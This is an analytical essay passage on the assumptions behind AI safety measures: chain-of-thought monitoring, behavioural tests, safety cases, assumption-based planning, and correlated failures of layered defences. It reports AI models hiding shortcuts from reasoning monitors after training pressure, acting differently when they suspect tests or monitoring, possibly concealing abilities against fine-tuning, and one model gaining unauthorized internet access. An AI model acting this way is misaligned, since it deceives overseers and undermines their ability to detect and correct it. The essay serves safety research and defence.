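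The choice of test matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no speedup on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A trigger based on any one of these measures could miss a change in an ability that the others capture. Benchmark scores may also overstate success in real work, for which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found much shorter task lengths.

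A company could combine several triggers, testing whenever it pretrains a new model, whenever an ability score rises by a set amount, and at least every six months. The rise in score would have triggered tests between GPT-4o and o3, and the new pretrained models would have triggered them in 2026. Nobody would have had to predict either development. The company would run some unnecessary tests, and it would still have to decide about computing power before each training run, because the other triggers provide no information about a model that does not exist yet.

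## Claims behind behavioural tests and the reading of written reasoning

Probes, lists of features and scaling laws all depend on claims about the inside of a network or about how networks change with size. A developer could try to avoid such claims by leaving the inside alone and watching only what a model writes and does. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists disagree about how networks represent concepts.
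2. A measure that never reads a network's activations does not depend on how the network represents concepts.
3. Anyone can observe what a model writes and does without a theory of how it works.
4. Therefore, a measure that uses only the model's text and actions does not depend on contested science.

The conclusion doesn't follow, although all three premises are reasonable. A safety measure requires staff to use what they can see to infer something they can't, such as why the model acted as it did or how it will act next month. That inference depends on a claim connecting the two, and the claim may be as uncertain as any about directions in activations.

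Even monitoring an AI agent's actions requires such claims. METR has built a monitor that checks each action an agent takes during a test and can block it. In a September 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Haskins and colleagues set out the claims that must hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each and the remaining gaps. Developers need further claims when they read a model's written reasoning or rely on tests of its behaviour before release.

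### What a monitor needs the text to show

Developers use other language models to check a reasoning model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports that this method caught models such as OpenAI's o3-mini cheating on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and GPT-4o, a weaker model, was good enough to do it.

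Four months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations gave the first full statement of what the method assumes, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The method works only if hard tasks require a model to reason in text, the text reflects the computation, training does not reshape the text, and future designs still produce it. All four assumptions are about how networks compute and learn, though none mentions features or directions. Korbak and colleagues warned that each could stop being true.

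### Why hard tasks require text

The claim about hard tasks follows largely from the design of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, and within that pass results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which the next pass takes as input.

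Suppose a model has 100 layers, and a calculation takes 5,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If each layer can do one step, the calculation takes 50 passes, and the model has to write at least 49 tokens to carry its progress from one pass to the next.

Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its text as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. The need to use text as working memory is close to a mathematical fact, but the claim that people can understand it is based on observations of models that learned from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

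The argument doesn't establish how difficult a task has to be before a model needs to write out its reasoning, and that threshold has changed quickly. AISI tested which mathematics problems models could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The 40-minute figure may be too high. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, quotes a warning in the model's system card (OpenAI's published account of its tests) that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, may have inflated AISI's early estimate.

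The same post quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth can't explain most of a nearly sevenfold rise in difficulty. According to the transformer argument, only a limited number of steps fit into one pass, but a better model can evidently do much more with the same number of steps.

The limit matters because models need to write out their reasoning only for harms that are too difficult to carry out otherwise. Korbak and colleagues thought many of the most severe harms would require long planning, but called this an open question. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore asks developers to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. A result for one model would not apply to a successor that can do more without writing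 out its reasoning.

On easier tasks, models often reason in text even when they don't need to. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in that text, but innocent-looking text is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the relevant reasoning in its activations.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

A model can use text as working memory and still leave out the reasons for what it does. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it accurately described how the model had reached its answer, and found that it was not always faithful.

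Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring without being completely faithful, even if it leaves out a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a system's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The paper measures this with 13 evaluations. In some of them, researchers changed one thing about a task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the text that the change had affected the answer.

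In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. But the results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on one test of whether models tell users what they want to hear.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. A model that can't control its written reasoning when asked probably can't control it to mislead a monitor either.

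About six months later, new results weakened that reassurance. In system card figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 percent of cases for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These tests measure what a model can do when told to, not how often it does so in ordinary use. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said that the monitors the company uses, which read actions as well as reasoning, remained reliable.

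### What happens when training acts on the text

Reinforcement learning puts little pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning as long as the score depends only on the final answer. If training also penalizes reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour or by changing only what it writes. Developers face the same problem when they train a model against a probe.

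*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found in one of its own training runs. The company had penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

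The model used words associated with shortcuts 61 percent less often, but solutions with the characteristics of a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Combining these figures suggests that a monitor would have missed roughly 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, because they went unmentioned. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were about 126 by the end, and about 46 of those went unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, but anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the penalty was working.

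The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. The counts also depend on how well researchers can recognize a shortcut from the finished solution. Still, the penalty is the likely cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Such a policy can't rule out accidents, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic has disclosed one too.

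Rewarding answers for looking good may also change the written reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. In 2025, OpenAI examined two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that neither had materially reduced monitorability. But in April 2026, METR reported that a little fine-tuning on instructions about the reasoning raised four models' average control over their reasoning from 2.9 to 8.8 percent, on tasks unlike those in the training data. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase this control.

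OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mainly to greater ability, and denies that direct pressure on the text or changes to the architecture caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that ability explains a large part of the decline but argues that the rest is too far off the earlier trend for ability to explain. OpenAI may be able to reverse the decline if a particular training choice caused it, but if ability is responsible, every developer will run into the same problem, which the post describes as the worse outcome. OpenAI's November study at least partly supports the ability explanation. Like draganover, OpenAI links lower pretraining loss to more unwritten reasoning, and it expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

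### From conduct under test to conduct in use

In a behavioural test, testers give a model tasks and count how often it misbehaves, without needing any written reasoning from it. They assume that it will misbehave at roughly the same rate once people start using it.

Running more tests reduces the role of chance but does nothing about a difference between testing and use. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its rate of misbehaviour under test is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1 percent. Now suppose the model suspects a test in a share s of the cases, and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining cases provide information about real use, where it has no such suspicion, and the limit becomes

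3 / ((1 − s) × n)

If s is 0.96, only 120 of the 3,000 tests count, and the limit rises to 2.5 percent.

That value of s comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), where a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Assuming that suspicion always changes behaviour is much too pessimistic, since a model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. But the assumption can't be dismissed entirely, because 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

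According to a November 2026 article by Help Net Security, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same month, Girit, Hariharan and Shor described in METR's *Notes* using AI agents to explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Good behaviour in an alignment evaluation is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, even if no model has exploited the difference.

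Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. Before release, AISI has tested several Claude models in simulations of how AI companies might use models internally for safety research. Tests of ability have a different weakness, because a model may cheat and pass without having the ability being measured. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

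Behavioural tests can work without written reasoning, but one of the main checks on them depends on it. Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested because its written reasoning mentions the suspicion. If models come to write down less of their reasoning, they could mention suspicion less often even if they suspect tests as much as before, or more. Testers would then become more confident in their results when they should be less confident.

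### How much measurement can settle

People who defend these methods can accept all of this and still prefer them to methods that read activations. They reply that researchers can measure whether the claims hold, and that the claims would survive a change in the theory of representations. If researchers discovered that networks store concepts in some entirely unexpected form, a list of features from a sparse autoencoder would lose much of its justification, but the discovery would not change the result of a test in which a monitor caught 90 percent of staged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

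This reply is largely right, and the decline in Astra's monitorability supports it. OpenAI detected the decline with its standard evaluations, the first suite of which it had published nine months earlier. Other measures are easy to apply. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate a text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report them to the EU's AI Office.

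However, a measure can give a warning only once somebody has built it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any later model up to October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. Measurements of today's models are also of little use for predicting how fast things will change. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to erode. By December, AISI's follow-up study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), had found that some of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

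Developers may also be able to repair the text. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They use mutual information, which for reasoning C and output Y is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to cheat or not, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a reader of the reasoning can always predict whether the model cheats with a 90 percent chance of being right, H(Y|C) is about 0.47 bits, so reading the reasoning has removed about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

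The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so it avoids teaching a model to satisfy a particular monitor. But it does train on the written reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues had warned could make that reasoning less faithful.Highly predictive text may also still omit the reason for the output it predicts.

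A simpler option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. In OpenAI's experiments, the smaller model was similarly capable and easier to monitor but used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

### Changes in design that would end the evidence

Hard tasks require text only if a model has no other way to carry results back to its early layers. In some experimental designs, a model can feed its activations back into itself instead of writing a token. In others, it can run the same layers repeatedly before writing anything, which researchers call recurrent depth. If the 100-layer model ran through its layers 50 times per token, the 5,000-step calculation would fit between two tokens and need no text.

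Astra already uses recurrent depth to a small extent. The news caused alarm in September 2026, and some critics softened their view after Pachocki gave the figure for depth. OpenAI says that the technique has had little effect on monitorability so far, and that the company will not accept a loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this commitment is vague. The technique improves performance, so competitors have a reason to use more of it. A company that did would lose the argument from necessity even if its models still wrote plausible reasoning, and a reader could not tell from the text alone that the models no longer needed to write it.

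Written reasoning could also lose its value even if architectures don't change. Models write understandable reasoning largely because they learned language from people. With enough reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, the text could drift away from readable English. And if pretraining keeps improving, models may do more and more dangerous tasks without writing anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company is already becoming less able to rely on monitoring written reasoning.

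Behavioural tests would still work after all of these changes, since testers could still count what a model does. They would fail if models could reliably tell a test from real use and behaved differently in the two. They would also lose much of their value if developers let models keep learning after release, because the model in use would gradually diverge from the one tested.

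## Recording assumptions and noticing when they fail

Developers often can't tell in advance which scientific claim will fail. They can still write down which claims each safety measure depends on, decide what evidence would show that a claim had failed, and agree on how to respond. Safety engineers and military planners each developed a method for this before AI developers needed one.

### Safety cases

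A safety case is a written argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, count six UK industries that use it and work out how AI developers could use it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

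The simplest kind of case claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so testers use safer stand-in tasks, such as answering questions about weapon development. The developer's evidence is that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on correct examples. As Clymer and colleagues point out, this evidence supports the claim only if several assumptions hold:

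- A model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail at the real thing.
- Fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model won't gain the ability while it is in use.
- The testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model.

A defeater is a finding that would undercut the argument. It may contradict the claim, as when a better prompt gets the model to complete a stand-in task. It may also remove support for the claim without showing it to be false. If researchers showed that the model could hide its abilities by resisting fine-tuning, its test scores would stay the same but would no longer be evidence of safety. Listing possible defeaters in advance prompts staff to look for findings of this second kind, which are easy to miss because they don't change any figure in the safety case.

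Clymer and colleagues expect the arguments to change as models become more capable. Developers would first argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe, then that restrictions would stop it, then that it behaves well even though it could cause one, and eventually that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. They think that showing a capable model would keep behaving well would probably require fundamental research advances. They also recommend that auditors keep checking each case after approving it and revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it.

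By 2026, developers were applying the idea to training as well as release. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gave a reason for starting so early: risks now emerge during development, and progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

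OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the resulting arrangements. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The September incident would have been a defeater for any claim that a model in training could not reach the internet. The continual tests are a way to find the next such flaw before a model exploits it outside a test.

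Critics doubt that the method can be relied on this heavily. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers normally draw a boundary around the system, specify the conditions it will operate in, and consider its intended use rather than attacks on it. Long argues that applying these steps to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements and, under pressure to let progress continue, to approve dangerous models.

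That is a serious objection to using a safety case alone to decide whether a company may go ahead, which is the practice Westover criticizes. It is a weaker objection to keeping a record of assumptions. Staff can use a record to notice that one of their reasons for trusting a safety measure no longer holds, even if the remaining reasons never amounted to proof.

### Assumption-based planning

The American research institute RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been planning for one likely future by extending current trends, but this approach became unreliable as the Soviet Union collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step method that instead starts from an existing plan and identifies its assumptions.

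Planners first list the plan's assumptions and identify the important ones, whose failure would significantly change the plan. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions load-bearing. One Army doctrine assumed that the United States would fight alongside allies. The Army cared a great deal about allies, but this assumption was unimportant in the planning sense because the doctrine would have been the same without them. The doctrine also implicitly assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it made little sense if they were not.

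Planners then look for vulnerable load-bearing assumptions, which are those that some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers. To stop experts from just extending current trends, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 of them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. The experts could ask only ten yes-or-no questions about the world to work out what the Army was now for. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and relevant, such as the United States giving up its role as the world's policeman.

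If the list is too long, the RAND researchers advise ranking assumptions by importance multiplied by the probability of failure. In the notation used earlier, that is

(P(F|not-A) − P(F|A)) × P(not-A)

In the earlier example, with 90 percent confidence in the claim, the chance that the claim is false accounts for 0.58 × 0.1 = 0.058 of the filter's total risk of 0.078. For the human approval rule, it accounts for 0.001. A developer with limited time should therefore check the filter's assumption first.

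The third step is to choose signposts, events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. For example, the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners thought the agreement might not survive Soviet political reform, so they listed politicians and economists who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1985 Gorbachev brought one of the listed economists to Moscow as chief economic adviser.

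The method's last two steps are shaping, which means acting to keep the assumption true, and hedging, which means preparing for its failure. Dewar gives the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. A developer who relies on a probe can shape by fine-tuning only the layers after the one the probe reads. This keeps the activations at that layer the same for any given prompt, but it restricts what fine-tuning can change. The developer can hedge by keeping ready another classifier that does not read activations.

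There is little evidence that assumption-based planning works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar says he told a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed that the company should consider a downturn, but the market fell before it had fully done so.

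### Google DeepMind's published assumptions

DeepMind's safety plan, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, rests on five stated assumptions. Three of them are that AI will not stop improving at human level, that very capable AI could arrive by 2030, and that AI could greatly accelerate AI research. If any of these is wrong, DeepMind will mostly have prepared for something that didn't happen. The downside would be that the plan favours methods developers could apply at short notice and leaves out longer-term research that might produce stronger guarantees. Nothing since then has suggested a ceiling at human level, and acceleration looks more likely than it did. Anthropic now expects enough of it to have triggered the threshold in its own safety policy.

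The plan depends on the other two assumptions. One is that companies will keep building AI in the current way, by applying learning and search to growing amounts of computing power and data, with steadily better algorithms. According to the plan, if progress stalls, much of the research behind it will matter less, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a new way of building AI replaces the current one, many of the plan's methods will no longer be appropriate, and DeepMind will have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

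Neither has happened. But the plan defines the current approach so broadly that the assumption could hold while particular safety measures fail. Its examples of a different approach are digital copies of human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. Recurrent depth, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already uses a little, fits within the current approach, yet heavier use of it could remove a main reason for trusting monitors that read written reasoning. A company that watched only the broad assumption would get no warning of this, so each measure also needs its own list of narrower assumptions.

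The plan's reliance on trial and error rests on the remaining assumption, that general ability will not jump without a jump in inputs such as computing power. The plan can tolerate sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few tasks on which models had gone from guessing to over 90 percent accuracy in one step. In both examples they give, that step involved roughly ten times as much computing power for training, or more. They say that less predictable progress would require wider safety margins, and that if progress were unpredictable enough, no company could afford adequate protection.

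The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 does not by itself contradict this assumption, because the plan sets no limit on progress per year. The capability indexes showed no matching break, which is mild evidence for the assumption. A proper test would compare ability with computing power and research effort. OpenAI has not published those figures alongside its losses, so for now only people inside the company can run that test.

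The plan tolerates a jump in one narrow ability because a lack of other abilities would probably still prevent serious harm. Astra's much greater ability to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps is also a problem for this reasoning. This ability matters mainly because it makes a model harder to monitor, and a model may already have the other abilities it needs to cause serious harm.

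### A record for one probe

Suppose a developer uses a linear probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A second model reviews whatever the probe flags, and the rest go straight to the main model. Of 100,000 requests a day, 100 are harmful. The probe catches 90 percent of those and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The developer's record might look like this, with invented figures.

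| Assumption | Evidence | If it is false | Warning sign | Who checks, and when | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum can pick out harmful requests at this layer | None until the first test | The probe fails that test | It catches under 85% of test attacks | Probe team, before launch | Use a non-linear probe |
| Test attacks resemble real ones | The probe caught 90% of attacks from sources left out of training | New kinds of attack pass **silently** | Five or more attacks in a daily sample of 10,000 unflagged requests | Abuse team, daily | Second model reads every request |
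| The probe stays accurate after an update | It survived three earlier updates | It may miss attacks **silently** | It catches under 85% of 200 stored attacks, or flags over 2% of stored harmless prompts | Release team, before each update | Keep the old model in service and retrain the probe |
| Harmless traffic stays much the same | Six months of logs | False alarms overload the second model | The share flagged leaves the range 0.5–2% | Automatic alert, daily | Reset the threshold |
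| Every request reaches the probe | Engineers traced every route to the model | Some requests go unscreened **silently** | The model answers more requests than the probe scores | Automatic count, hourly | Block unscored requests |
| The second model judges flagged requests correctly | Staff agreed with 97 of 100 verdicts | It clears attacks **silently** | Staff disagree with over 10% of a sample of cleared requests | Abuse team, weekly | Staff review the most suspicious requests |

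Four of the six assumptions can fail while the share of requests flagged still looks normal. Their warning signs come instead from requests whose correct answer staff already know, from rechecking requests the system let through, or from comparing two counts that should match.

A larger daily sample reveals a failure sooner. When the probe is working, it misses 10 harmful requests a day, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests contains about one of them. If a new style of attack cuts the catch rate to 5 percent, the probe misses 95, and the sample contains nearly ten. A warning triggered by five or more harmful requests in the sample would then go off on about 96 percent of days, but only once or twice a year by chance while the probe was working. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful request even after the failure, too few for a single day's result to be good evidence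 of it. If the second model read the 10,000 first and staff checked the requests it picked out, this would cost about a tenth as much as having the model read everything.

Testing the probe on the 200 stored attacks after an update gives a clearer result. A probe that still catches 90 percent of such attacks would score below 85 percent on this test by chance about once in a hundred updates. But stored attacks can reveal failures only on kinds of attack the developer already knows, so the record needs both checks.

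How often to check depends on what could break the assumption. A model update happens on a known date, so the release team can test the probe before any user gets the update. But a new kind of attack can appear on any day, and if the abuse team sampled only every 30 days, it would go unnoticed for 15 days on average. At 85 extra misses a day, that is about 1,300 missed harmful requests.

The developer should choose the thresholds before seeing the results. A team about to release an update has an incentive to explain away a catch rate of 80 percent, and that is harder if the team has already recorded a threshold of 85 percent. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the people who attack a safety measure separate from those who build it, so that the two groups are less likely to have the same blind spots.

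Each fallback must also work without the assumption that failed. Retraining the probe after an update works only if the property is still linearly readable. If it is not, the developer can keep the old model in service, since that model has not changed.

### Assumptions that nobody thought of

One objection to recording assumptions is that people can list only those they have thought of, and the most dangerous may be one that never occurred to them. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can't know when a list is complete, and their findings strengthen the objection. They identified 23 assumptions behind the Army doctrine, 15 stated and 8 unstated. They printed nine as examples, and the only ones they judged arguably important were unstated.

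But those findings also show that people can uncover unstated assumptions. The RAND researchers looked for choices in the doctrine. An army that favours attack over defence must be assuming something about the wars it will fight, whereas a promise to train good soldiers reveals very little. Dewar also suggests showing the list to outsiders and telling them, "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." Outsiders often add an assumption that seems obvious to them.

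A fraud investigator, for example, might look at the record above and ask what happens if a user splits an attack into twenty requests that each look harmless. Every row depends on the unstated assumption that harm is visible in a single request. The developer could add that assumption to the record, note that there is no evidence for it, and start reviewing a sample of whole account histories.

Clymer and colleagues propose a more formal version of this outside review. Independent experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which recommended risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on possible failures. Someone who reads only a safety case may not notice which dangers it leaves out.

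Some harmful assumptions are ones people have thought of but wrongly believe they aren't relying on. The Castle Bravo planners officially declined to rely on the theory of trapped debris, but their forecast still depended on it. They could have discovered this by asking how the forecast would change if the theory were false.

Some warning signs also work for causes that nobody listed. Reviewers who read the daily sample of unflagged requests can notice that attacks are getting through, whether the cause is a new style of attack, a software fault or something no one has imagined. They would still miss the split attack, because each part would look harmless on its own.

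The method can't help much when the warning sign is deceptive. Dewar and colleagues worried about enemies who send false messages, and a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would create the same problem. The method also doesn't help when the first clear sign of failure is the disaster itself, or when no fallback is left by the time the sign appears. A developer that screens requests on its own servers can switch to the second model within a day. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, however quickly it learns that an assumption was wrong.

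## Whether several defences fail together

A developer may learn too late that an assumption was wrong. Using several defences at once, which engineers call defence in depth, means that one can hold when another fails. The psychologist James Reason compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that defence fails, and an accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

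Google DeepMind's safety plan uses defence in depth against misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates its appeal with an example of ten safety techniques, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one technique makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is one in ten, the same as for a single technique.

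### Two monitors that rely on one claim

Suppose a developer screens requests with two monitors that both rely on the claim that the model stores harmfulness as a direction. Each misses 5 percent of attacks if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is false. Each monitor's overall chance of missing an attack is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.135

Someone who treats the monitors as independent would multiply 0.135 by itself and expect both to miss 1.8 percent of attacks. But the claim is either true for both monitors or false for both. Even if they fail independently within each of those cases, the chance that both miss an attack is

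0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 0.083

This is more than four times as high, and 97 percent of it comes from the case where the claim is false.

The 8.3 percent rate is an average over two possibilities, so nobody will observe it directly. If the claim is true, one attack in 400 gets past both monitors, and if it is false, about four in five do. Tests on a model where the claim holds would show only the one-in-400 rate, which is what we would expect if the monitors failed independently.

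Adding monitors of the same kind slowly lowers the chance that all of them miss an attack. With ten monitors, that chance is still 3.5 percent. The developer would need 17 to reach the 1.8 percent it expected from two.

One defence that does not rely on the claim achieves the same. If it fails 13.5 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, and its failures are otherwise independent of the monitor's, the chance that both fail is 0.135 × 0.135, or 1.8 percent. The table shows what happens when the developer keeps the first monitor and pairs it with a different defence.

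| Second defence | Fails alone | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identical monitor | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Better monitor, same claim (misses 1% if the claim is true, 90% if false) | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Defence that does not use the claim | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Weaker defence that does not use the claim | 30% | 4.1% |
| Very weak defence that does not use the claim | 60% | 8.1% |

Making the second monitor five times as reliable when the claim is true barely changes the total. A defence that fails 60 percent of the time does just as well as the improved monitor, because it stops 40 percent of the attacks that get through when the claim is false, while the improved monitor stops only 10 percent.

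The advantage depends on how doubtful the claim is. Adding the defence that fails 30 percent of the time is better than adding a second, identical monitor only if the claim has more than about a 2.3 percent chance of being false. If the claim is more certain than that, the developer should add the second monitor, which is the stronger defence.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method's reliability depends on the versions making different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, but no experiment had properly tested whether such programs fail independently.

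*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first rigorous test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

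Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. A shared education at one university doesn't explain this, because programs from one university failed on the same inputs as programs from the other.

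Some programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only one of the two angles at which they do. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson added that programs also failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. The link between these failures was the calculation that a particular input required.

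Knight and Leveson's critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that none of the critics' own experiments had tested for independence, and that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had since found dependent failures too. They had never concluded that the method was useless. In their data, groups of three programs failed about 0.004 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent for single programs. It was a mistake, though, to expect the much larger improvement that independent failures would give.

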